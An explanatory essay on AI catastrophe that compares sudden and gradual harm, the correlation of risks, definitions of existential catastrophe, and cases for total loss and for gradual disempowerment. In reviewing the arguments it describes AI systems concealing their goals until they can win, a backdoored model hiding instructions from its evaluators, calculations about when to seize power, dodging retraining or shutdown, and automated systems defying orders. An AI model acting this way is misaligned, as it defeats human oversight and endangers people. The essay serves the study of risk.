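# Sudden or gradual AI catastrophe, and how much value would survive it

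## How fast harm comes and how much is lost are separate questions

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence that threatens a large part of humanity or of its future. The harm might come from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. It might come from people who use AI as a weapon, or from slow changes in economies and governments as machines take over work and decisions. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces worry about such a catastrophe to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines dominating humanity, and follows it through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the present.

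Public discussion tends to reduce the subject to one number, "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that spread online in September 2026, after a researcher posted about resigning from the AI company Anthropic, when millions of people learned that experts put the odds at 10%, 20% or more. Such a number leaves out how quickly the harm would come and how much would be left afterwards. If two people both say 10%, one may have in mind machines killing everybody within a week, and the other governments losing control over forty years while daily life goes on.

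### Speed and extent

Pace and extent vary independently, which gives four combinations. "Total" here means that almost nothing of long-run value remains.

| | Total loss | Partial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off | AI agents attack power and water systems in many countries at once; millions die within weeks and the survivors rebuild |
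| Gradual | Disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption wear down institutions for decades, until a modest shock brings a collapse with no recovery | Law and custom settle into treating conscious AI systems as property; people prosper, but the future stays permanently worse than it could have been |

The paperclip case is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the slow collapse follows Kasirzadeh. The worry about conscious machines as property comes from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025). The cases of total loss are hypothetical. If the 2026 International AI Safety Report is right that today's AI cannot cause humanity to lose control, no present system could bring them about. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that judgement, and adds that some AI agents have recently acted on their own, and maliciously, in ways that resemble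 the behaviour people fear.

A sudden disaster need not be a total one, because people can block it at several stages. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) separates how a catastrophe starts doing damage, how it grows to global scale, and how it reaches everyone. People can prevent the start, respond before it spreads, or be resilient enough that some survive. An attack that takes a day to start may still fail to reach islands, submarines or countries with hand-operated water pumps, while a slow decline may reach everybody.

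Much of the literature defines its scenarios by both the speed and the extent of harm. Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt events that end humanity or ruin its prospects beyond recovery. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, concerns smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Both belong in the table's "total loss" column, so they differ in how the loss happens, and neither covers partial loss. The accumulative scenario also ends abruptly, so whether it looks sudden depends on when one starts measuring. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, also ties decisive risks to an agent or a coordinated group with centralised control. Speed and centralised control need not go together either, since a cascade of failures among automated systems could be very fast with nobody in charge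 of it.

Sudden total loss, sometimes called "joint doom", is one event, or a tightly linked set of events, that destroys everything of value at once. Staggered harms happen separately over time, and each leaves something intact, though together they may still add up to total loss.

### What makes a risk joint

Suppose that each of 8 billion people faces a 10% chance of death from AI, and that each person's fate is independent of everyone else's. About 800 million people would die, with a standard deviation of only about 27,000. The chance that everyone dies would be 0.1 to the power of 8 billion, which is effectively zero. More than 7 billion people would survive, and civilisation would continue, however damaged.

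Now suppose that everyone shares a single 10% risk, so that there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that everybody does. Each person's risk is the same as before, and so is the expected number of deaths, 800 million. But there is now also a 10% chance of losing the whole human future. If F is the value of that future, not counting the lives of people now alive, the expected loss from independent risks is 800 million lives and practically none of F, while the expected loss from the shared risk is 800 million lives plus 0.1 × F.

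Most real risks lie somewhere between these extremes. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) works out the case of two people. If each person's chance of dying stays fixed, raising the correlation between their fates raises the chance that both die. It also makes the distribution of deaths "more catastrophic", meaning that the outcomes are more spread out around the same average. If both face a 10% risk and the correlation is ρ, the chance that both die is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. That is 1% for independent risks, 5.5% for a correlation of one half, and 10% when the two always live or die together.

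Bernard and colleagues point out that, for larger groups, correlations between pairs of people do not determine the whole pattern of deaths. Suppose the world has 200 equally large countries, everyone in a country lives or dies together, with a 10% chance of death, and the countries' fates are independent. Expected deaths are still 800 million, now in blocks of 40 million, but the chance that all 200 countries perish is only one in 10 to the power of 200. The long future depends on whether one cause can reach the last group of survivors, and we can't determine that from a high correlation among most people.

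Deaths are not always worse when they happen together. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) describe an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of four aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but if they fly together there is almost no chance that some of them will be left to mourn the others. Of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show people preferring a gamble that concentrates deaths over one with the same expected toll spread more evenly, three show the opposite, and three are mixed. Most of the survey questions involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they measure attitudes to large accidents and provide little evidence about extinction. The results do suggest that the case against a shared risk has to rest on what is lost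 besides the people themselves.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made that case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills 100%. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater. In a population of 8 billion, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the 100% war would kill only 80 million more. Parfit gave the last 1% more weight because of the future that would be lost, since civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion more. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, reports on a study that asked ordinary people to make this comparison, and blames gut feeling for keeping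 the long term out of their answers.

Parfit's ranking depends on the 80 million survivors recovering. If they never rebuild, a war that kills 99% of people may destroy nearly as much of the future as extinction would.

### Existential catastrophe

The usual name for an event that costs the future is an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have been worth. Bostrom gave the standard account in a 2013 article in the journal *Global Policy*. A risk is existential, on his definition, if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to destroy for good most of what that life could desirably have become. He sorted the outcomes into four classes:

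- Human extinction.
- Permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never reach technological maturity, his term for something close to the highest attainable level of technology.
- Flawed realisation, in which civilisation reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination, in which civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently wrecks them.

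Extinction is thus only one of the four classes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, goes further and argues that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. In one of its examples, a misaligned superintelligence takes power, builds a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. This outcome is an AI takeover, which means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power, whether or not people survive.

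Bostrom's wording is hard to apply to losses that are probably, but not certainly, permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It would be odd to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, but also odd to call it one if humanity later escaped and recovered. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the probability-weighted average of the value of possible futures. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 before the regime arises, and the chance of escape is 10%. The takeover cuts expected value to about 10, and if the hope of escape later disappears, it falls to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count these as two existential catastrophes,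 so even total loss can happen in stages.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compares these definitions and favours something close to the expected-value one. She defines the value of humanity's future as the amount that immediate, painless extinction would remove. A "large fraction" is inevitably vague, and she writes that 90% would do but 50% would also be reasonable.

Awkwardly, harms that together destroy most of the future's value can each fall below that threshold. Suppose ten separate events each permanently remove a tenth of whatever value the future still has. After the tenth event, about 35% is left (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Nearly two thirds of the value is gone, yet no single event came near either of Greaves's thresholds. Ord accepts this kind of result in his later book *The Precipice* (2020). As Kasirzadeh notes, he reserves "catastrophe" for a single decisive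 event and doesn't apply it to combinations that are bad in sum. Counting only existential catastrophes therefore misses some of the ways the future could lose most of its value.

A loss can also occur before people notice it. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship uses powerful AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else still reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. Greaves places the catastrophe at the takeover and treats any later discovery as evidence that it had already happened. This is an example of lock-in, in which values, institutions or shares of power become effectively permanent.

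### Putting a number on partial loss

Economists and philosophers use gambles to give a precise meaning to the claim that a future keeps "half" of its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction, with no morally valuable successor to humanity, at 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. They value any other future by comparing a guarantee of it with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and near-term extinction otherwise. The future's value is the p at which the two options are equally good. A future is worth half of the best one if it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best future or extinction.

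The retained fraction is the value of an outcome divided by the value of the best outcome that was attainable. It is negative for a future so full of suffering that extinction would be better. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, the best future has a value of 1, and a gamble with a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of a terrible one is exactly as good as extinction. If V is the value of the terrible future, then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × V = 0, so V is −0.25.

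The method works only if a person's moral view can rank any two prospects, does so consistently, and obeys the other standard axioms of expected utility theory. On some reasonable views, certain outcomes cannot be compared at all, and Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that such views do not fit on the scale. The numbers also depend on the person's moral view as well as the facts. Of two people who agree on every fact about a future, one may give it 0.9 and the other 0.01, because the first cares mainly that people are free and happy, while the second cares about how many flourishing lives there could have been across the galaxies.

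Once each scenario has a probability and a fraction, a single sum combines them:

expected retained fraction = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Each p is the probability of a scenario and each r is its retained fraction. The scenarios must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 1. In an invented example, two forecasters both see a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and think the future is worth 0.8 if none occurs. The first means extinction, so the sum is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The second means a terrible setback from which civilisation mostly recovers, worth 0.7, so the sum is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.78. If the future without a catastrophe were worth 0.4 instead of 0.8, the first forecaster's total would fall by 0.32, from 0.64 to 0.32. The risk of extinction had lowered it by only 0.16, from 0.8 to 0.64.

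*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of a small permanent loss that outweighs a small chance of total loss. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian controls would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. In expectation, 99% of the value remains without the government and 95% with it. The result changes under Dichotomy, the claim that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best, because a lasting 5% loss would then hardly ever occur.

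Correlation between harms is most damaging when one part of the world could otherwise have replaced another. In the example of the 8 billion people, sharing the risk was far worse because any large group of survivors could have carried civilisation on. In other cases, correlation can be slightly better. Suppose that two AI-related harms each have a 20% chance of occurring and that each would halve whatever value the future has left. If they are independent, the expected retained fraction is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If they always occur together, it is slightly higher, at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, because the second harm only ever halves what the first has already halved.

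### Present lives and the long future

So far, "value" has meant both the lives of people now living and the long future that could follow, and a catastrophe can destroy far more of one than of the other. Parfit's war kills 99% of people but may leave much of the long future intact if the survivors recover. The misaligned AI that keeps humans like pandas spares at least some people but wastes nearly all of the future. It therefore has to be clear which kind of value each estimate of the retained fraction measures.

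Philosophers disagree about the moral weight each deserves. On the total view, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in every life ever lived. Future people could vastly outnumber present ones, so on this view the long-term future outweighs the present in almost any calculation. This is one argument for strong longtermism, the position that what matters most about today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. Greaves lists several views on which extinction is less clearly an enormous loss. Some give relieving suffering strong priority over creating happiness. Others hold that humans harm other species so much that an early end to humanity would be a gain overall. Someone who doesn't consider extinction a great loss can still dread a permanent AI-backed tyranny, but will need to judge how bad it is by comparison with something other than extinction.

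Greaves finds it unclear what person-affecting views imply about extinction. These are roughly views on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On a strict version, people who never come to exist lose nothing, and extinction is bad because of the deaths and suffering of those alive at the time. Someone who holds that version has little reason to fear a shared 10% risk of death more than 8 billion independent 10% risks, since expected deaths are 800 million either way. Schelling's family example even gives a reason to fear the shared risk less, because it would leave nobody to grieve if it came about, while the independent risks would leave more than 7 billion survivors who each lose about a tenth of the people they know.

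## The case for sudden and total loss

The argument that AI would destroy everything of value in one event reached a wide audience through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, everyone on Earth will die. Much of the reasoning goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which described existential catastrophe as a plausible default outcome of building such a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it nearly certain and want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence.

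The argument has four steps. Training gives an AI goals that nobody chose; the AI behaves well until it can win; it becomes too capable for people to stop; and the first real test leaves no chance to learn from failure. These steps mostly explain why the loss would be sudden. Whether it would also be total depends on what the AI would do with the world afterwards.

### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI with a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. They don't write its goals directly, and many different sets of goals could produce the same high scores. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay-length version of the case, compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans only for passing on their genes, but it gave them stand-in drives, such as a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until they invented junk food.

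An AI can have a goal in this sense without any feelings or desires. Stockfish, the top chess program, keeps playing towards a win, adjusting its moves to whatever its opponent does. MIRI expects the same persistence from any system that can carry out long projects in the real world, because a system that gave up at each obstacle would never finish one.

The comparison with evolution is weak in places. Evolution couldn't look ahead, and it favoured organisms that reproduced whether or not they cared about reproducing. Developers can plan, test a system in thousands of unusual situations, and aim at good motives as well as good results. MIRI grants that machine learning is much less random than natural selection, but replies that training still acts on behaviour, and that an AI can pass an ethics test without holding the values the test is about. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of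 good goals, but to be nearly certain that an AI's goals are bad, one must also believe that very few of the goals that fit its training are safe.

### Behaving well until it can win

Suppose a system has an unwanted goal and understands its own position. If it reveals the goal, its developers will retrain it or switch it off, and it won't achieve the goal. If it behaves as they wish, they will keep running it and give it more access. A capable system therefore has a reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever its goal. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". Until then, its behaviour may even improve as it becomes more intelligent.

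Some laboratory evidence suggests that AI systems can hide their intentions. MIRI cites the "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which researchers at Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training. The model hid them during evaluations and reasoned, though incompetently, about when to lie so that its evaluators would release it. The experiment is evidence that a model can conceal a goal, but because the researchers planted the instructions, it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training would give a model a goal worth concealing.

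Waiting also makes sense only if the system expects to be around later. In a hypothetical case, an AI has a 10% chance of seizing power if it tries today and would have a 95% chance in two years, but there is a 90% chance that its developers will replace it before then. If it waits, its chance of success is 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. Its chance is slightly better if it tries now, but that attempt has a 90% chance of failing visibly.

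This is one reason to expect weaker systems to try early, and others may blunder. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI failure that could prompt people to prevent a worse one. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates the idea of a catastrophe without warning with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and argues that this idea looks weaker than it once did because developers keep changing their models and AI abilities have turned out to be uneven.

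In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They argue that a survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a much less capable system, and that survivors might blame the terrorist who used it or decide that they need smarter AI. This reply supports the prediction of total loss better than the prediction of no warning. If clumsy attempts come first, a series of harms would occur over time before a fatal event. The outcome would then depend on how institutions respond to the early harms, which the incidents of 2026 have begun to test.

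### Past the point of resistance

An AI could win if it had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete domination of the world. At a minimum, MIRI imagines an AI equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI acknowledges that their experiments wouldn't speed up to match, but expects them to plan more, test less, and favour tiny machines or engineered microbes that work and multiply quickly. The heat and waste from self-copying machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

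The size of the advantage depends on how far thinking can replace experiment, which probably varies greatly between fields such as software and biology. An AI that could break into any computer might still need years of laboratory work before it could do without human labour.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that AI's abilities may jump even when the inputs grow smoothly. If each neutron in a lump of uranium produces slightly less than one more on average, the chain reaction dies out, but with a little more uranium it runs away. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and look very similar inside, but only humans have been to the moon. AI that designs better AI might cross a similar threshold. These comparisons make a jump credible but don't show where it would happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows.

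They also hold that their conclusion would stand if progress were slow. How fast AI gains ability is separate from how fast it does harm once it acts. A system might take thirty years to overtake humans and still strike within a week, provided it had hidden its intentions throughout. The suddenness of the loss therefore depends more on concealment than on the pace of research. Slow progress would still help, since it gives people longer to notice the concealment and produces more weak systems that might reveal it.

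### Only one real test

Aligning an AI means giving it the goals its developers intend. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the book's supplement, divides AI development at the point where AI systems could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers can safely test their alignment methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague could be trusted with a country by making him the mock dictator of a town, where he'd know that the townspeople could still beat him up. Developers might fool a weak AI into believing that it had a real weapon, but the test would cover only systems weak enough to be fooled.

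Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *Asterisk Magazine*, objected that if progress is continuous, developers will have more than one try. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, compares the situation to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, but if their one attempt to deflect the asteroid fails, everyone dies. Collier could accept this and still be right that developers learn something from failures with weak systems. The disagreement is over how much of what they learn would apply to a system strong enough to defeat humanity.

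*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* is more sceptical. It criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for discussing accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. It also finds no sign, in experience with AI so far, of a single threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. That experience can't rule out such a threshold, because all of it comes from systems below one. But if AI's abilities remain uneven, developers may first encounter systems that are dangerous in one field and harmless in others, which would make the last step smaller.

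### Why so little would be left

For people now alive, the case for total loss rests mainly on resources and rivalry. People need air, water, food and sunlight, all of which an AI could put to other uses. They could also build a second AI to compete with the first. The AI would not have to hate people to destroy them. MIRI compares them to the crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without thinking about it.

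Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, point out that survival would require much less than shared values. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics or space exploration might leave people alone. But they doubt that such indifference would protect anyone for long, because most goals require scarce resources, people would keep trying to control the AI, and if one system flew off into space, AI companies would build another. Whether a victorious AI might deliberately spare some people is a separate dispute.

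The long future could go well or badly with or without humans. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they are simply siding with humans against AIs. They expect a misaligned AI to create a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it. Part of their reason is the fragility-of-value argument from Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, which holds that human value has many components and that losing one may ruin the whole. His best-known example is boredom. A superintelligence that shared every human value except the love of novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever.

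A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose that a good future consists of happiness, friendship, freedom and novelty, and that an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among them. Its goal covers the first three exactly as people would wish but leaves out novelty. Resources used for novelty do nothing for that goal, so the harder the AI optimises, the more of them it moves to the other three.

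The result depends on how the four goods combine. If all of them are essential, value can be modeled as the fourth root of their product, which is zero whenever any one of them is zero. If they can make up for one another, value can be modeled as the sum of their square roots, which gives each good diminishing returns. The retained fractions below are the value of each division divided by the value of the best one, which gives each good 25 units.

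| Units for novelty | Units for each other good | Retained if all four are essential | Retained if they can make up for one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 28.3 | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 31.7 | 80% | 96% |
| 1 | 33 | 55% | 91% |
| 0 | 33.3 | 0% | 87% |

If all four goods are essential, an AI that can shift only ten units away from novelty does little harm, and its goal would look nearly perfect. An AI with full control would shift all 25 and destroy all the value, with the last unit doing more damage than the other 24 together. If the goods can make up for one another, neglecting novelty completely loses only 13% of the value. Giving an essential good too little weight also does less damage than leaving it out. An AI that treated all four goods as essential, but gave novelty 1% of the weight and each of the others 33%, would leave one unit of novelty and retain 55%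 of the value.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the case of missing novelty is likely. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they write that engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost surely stop the AI before the job was finished. They expect the AI's goal to be much further off. If it contains none of the four goods, the AI has no reason to devote any resources to them, and the retained fraction is zero in both columns. The fragility argument is therefore needed mainly to answer people who hope for a near miss.

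An AI's goals might include at least a little concern for free people getting what they want, because language models learn from an enormous record of human writing in which that is a common theme. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs pick up preferences in this way, and add that a little concern could easily attach to the wrong thing. Such an AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, so the examples show that such concern could go wrong in many ways but leave open how likely that is for a system trained on human text.

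They concede that nobody would have to write out all of human value, since an AI might instead have the goal of doing what people mean, but they consider this possible only in principle and far beyond current methods. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) agrees that there is a significant chance of extinction but gives two reasons to doubt that destruction is almost certain. Superintelligent AI might itself preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity, as a worthy descendant, or developers might design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. In the first case, a large part of the long future could still be worth having even if humans died out.

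### The same argument applied to people

In an essay from his series on otherness and control in the age of AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal version of the fragility argument. The closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. A slightly wrong goal and the right one may favour much the same things among a limited set of options. But a powerful optimiser searches a vastly larger set, where the two goals may favour very different things. If the option that scores highest on the wrong goal has no connection to what the right goal favours, it is no better, in expectation, than a random arrangement of matter.

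Carlsmith doesn't find this argument conclusive, because it leaves open when and why the two goals would diverge. The last column of the table gives a case where they don't, even under the most extreme optimisation. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who observes that examples like the loss of boredom are rather particular ways of being slightly different.

His larger worry is that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with a future of one perfect experience, endlessly repeated, or with lives spent in machines that simulate a good life. If Yudkowsky is right that either would destroy nearly all value, those friends, given supreme power, would be about as bad from his point of view as an AI that makes paperclips. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most ordinary questions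 with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

One reply is that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that so far lacks a defence. Without it, a person who took the argument to its limit could trust only themselves with the future, and perhaps only their present self, since reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith instead thinks that a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If so, some differences in values are survivable, and anyone who thinks an AI's differences would be fatal has to explain what makes them worse. People are more like one another in body, genes and upbringing than they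 are like AIs, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make the difference.

The more widely the fragility argument applies, the less long-term value an AI takeover would destroy. Suppose a takeover would leave a retained fraction of 0. If the future under human control would have been worth 0.8, the takeover destroys 0.8. But if value is so fragile that most humans in charge would also have wasted the future, that future might have been worth only 0.05, and the takeover destroys 0.05, along with the lives of people now living.

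### Many AIs in place of one

Carlsmith suspects that much of the trouble comes from imagining any agent at all as dictator of the universe. People with different values live together partly because nobody has that much power, and AIs of similar strength might restrain one another in the same way. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a world of many comparable AIs is more likely than a world with one ruler, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware physically limits growth, the leading developers are closely matched, and weaker agents can form coalitions against a leader. Such a world would give people feedback and time to correct mistakes, though Millidge warns that competition could erode good values and that the AIs might fail to coordinate.

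Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on there being only one AI. Their book, as *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes it, allows for thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting for the day when a change of strategy would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a scheme in which AIs police one another would also get only one real test. A balance of power among AIs protects people only if people, or AIs that care about them, hold some of the power.

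MIRI argues that trade need not supply that protection. By the economic principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade with a weaker partner, but the stronger side may gain still more by taking what the weaker one has. MIRI gives the example of horses. Once people had cars, they stopped needing the horses' work and turned the surplus animals into glue.

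A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues the opposite. Population growth also fills the world with people who have different values and reduces each existing person's share of power, but it doesn't seem to have made existing people worse off. The commenter adds that this may not hold for AIs that are warlike, stand outside human culture, or naturally side with each other against humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these conditions.

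### What the conclusion depends on

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that an AI's goals conflict with human survival, that people be unable to resist its power, and that methods that worked on weaker systems fail. If any of these conditions is missing, the predicted catastrophe doesn't follow. The argument doesn't require a rapid rise in ability, a single dominant AI, or malice. Concealment affects only how sudden the catastrophe is, since an AI with openly hostile goals and overwhelming power could still destroy everything after a long and visible struggle. Lawfare's review of the book identifies three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

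MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene. If the three necessary steps were independent, each would need a probability of about 97% to reach that figure. The steps are correlated, because an AI able to overpower everyone would probably also be able to behave well in tests it recognised. Even a reader who treats them as independent and gives each an 80% chance arrives at about 51%.

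Someone who rejects the idea of an AI with its own goals may still expect a disaster. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create. People could then cause a sudden catastrophe using AI that did exactly what they asked. The fragility argument gives no reason to expect that catastrophe to be total, which it would be only if it killed everyone or the survivors never recovered.

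## The case for gradual loss of human control

AI that does exactly what people ask could also cause them to lose control gradually. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over the course of events, whether somebody seizes that influence or it declines gradually. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the loss as permanent when people no longer have meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People in that position might still be numerous and rich.

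The debate draws mainly on three versions of the argument. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that people would lose the ability to check and correct what automated institutions do. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that institutions serve people largely because they need people, and that AI would end that need. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock brings it down. Institutions mostly keep running in Kulveit's version and break down in Kasirzadeh's, while Christiano describes a slow decline that may or may not end in a breakdown.

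### Targets that are easy to measure

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder to learn by trial and error, because nobody can quickly measure whether he decided well. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to improve persuasion much faster than it improves honest advice.

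Public institutions have the same problem. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, of which residents report 800, and its government tells an AI system to cut the reports to 400. The system could prevent half the burglaries, or it could make reporting so tedious that half the victims give up. Either way, reports would fall to 400. A more capable system finds more ways to hit the target, including some that nobody thought to forbid. Christiano expects that companies will eventually profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and that investors will be surrounded by advisers who persuade them that their money has had an effect.

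For a while, people would notice such failures, choose better measures and ban the worst tricks. As the systems grew more complex, these repairs would become too hard for people to work out. People would then automate the repairs too, again with goals that are easy to measure. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would work against any large reform.

Christiano doubts there would ever be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer. Informed people would disagree about whether the aims of AI-run companies were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that stopped the process at home would fall behind economically and militarily.

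### When the automated systems fail together

The second part of Christiano's essay adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They would have a reason to behave well while they were weak, so training would tend to keep them. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he considers it very plausible that they would appear by default. They seem likely because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. However, training changes systems in small steps, and it might instil roughly the right goals before a system was clever enough to fake them.

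This scenario resembles the treacherous turn, except that the systems are spread throughout the economy and need no common plan. As long as human institutions can punish misbehavior, each system does better by being useful. If a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack weakens those institutions enough, some systems do better by taking what they can, which adds to the disorder and gives the others more reason to do the same.

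In a hypothetical country, 1,000 automated systems run payments, power and police, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail every day, and engineers get used to fixing them. If all the failures have one common cause, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 systems fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. Years of coping with ten failures a day would teach the engineers little about coping with a thousand. Christiano makes the related point that a society that deals well with small failures may never get a medium-sized one as a warning before the failure it can't survive.

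People can recover from ordinary accidents because nothing opposes the cleanup. After a correlated automation failure, the systems that caused it would still be there, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. Christiano also describes a quieter ending in which generals give an order, the automated army ignores it, and their attempts to respond fail for the same reason. He expects that if AI improves fast enough, events will look more like the traditional takeover story, with the same basic problems occurring inside one laboratory.

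### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues don't need AI systems that seek power. In their paper, a system is "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to software. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing about these systems guarantees it.
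2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
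5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If they drift together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They may even be unable to keep themselves alive, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people producing things for other people. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. If AI did the work, shops could still supply coffee, but they would no longer have the ordinary reason to supply it to those customers.

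States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will carry out his orders. Kulveit and colleagues see this need as a main reason governments provided mass education and extended political rights. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could outlive the people it harms.

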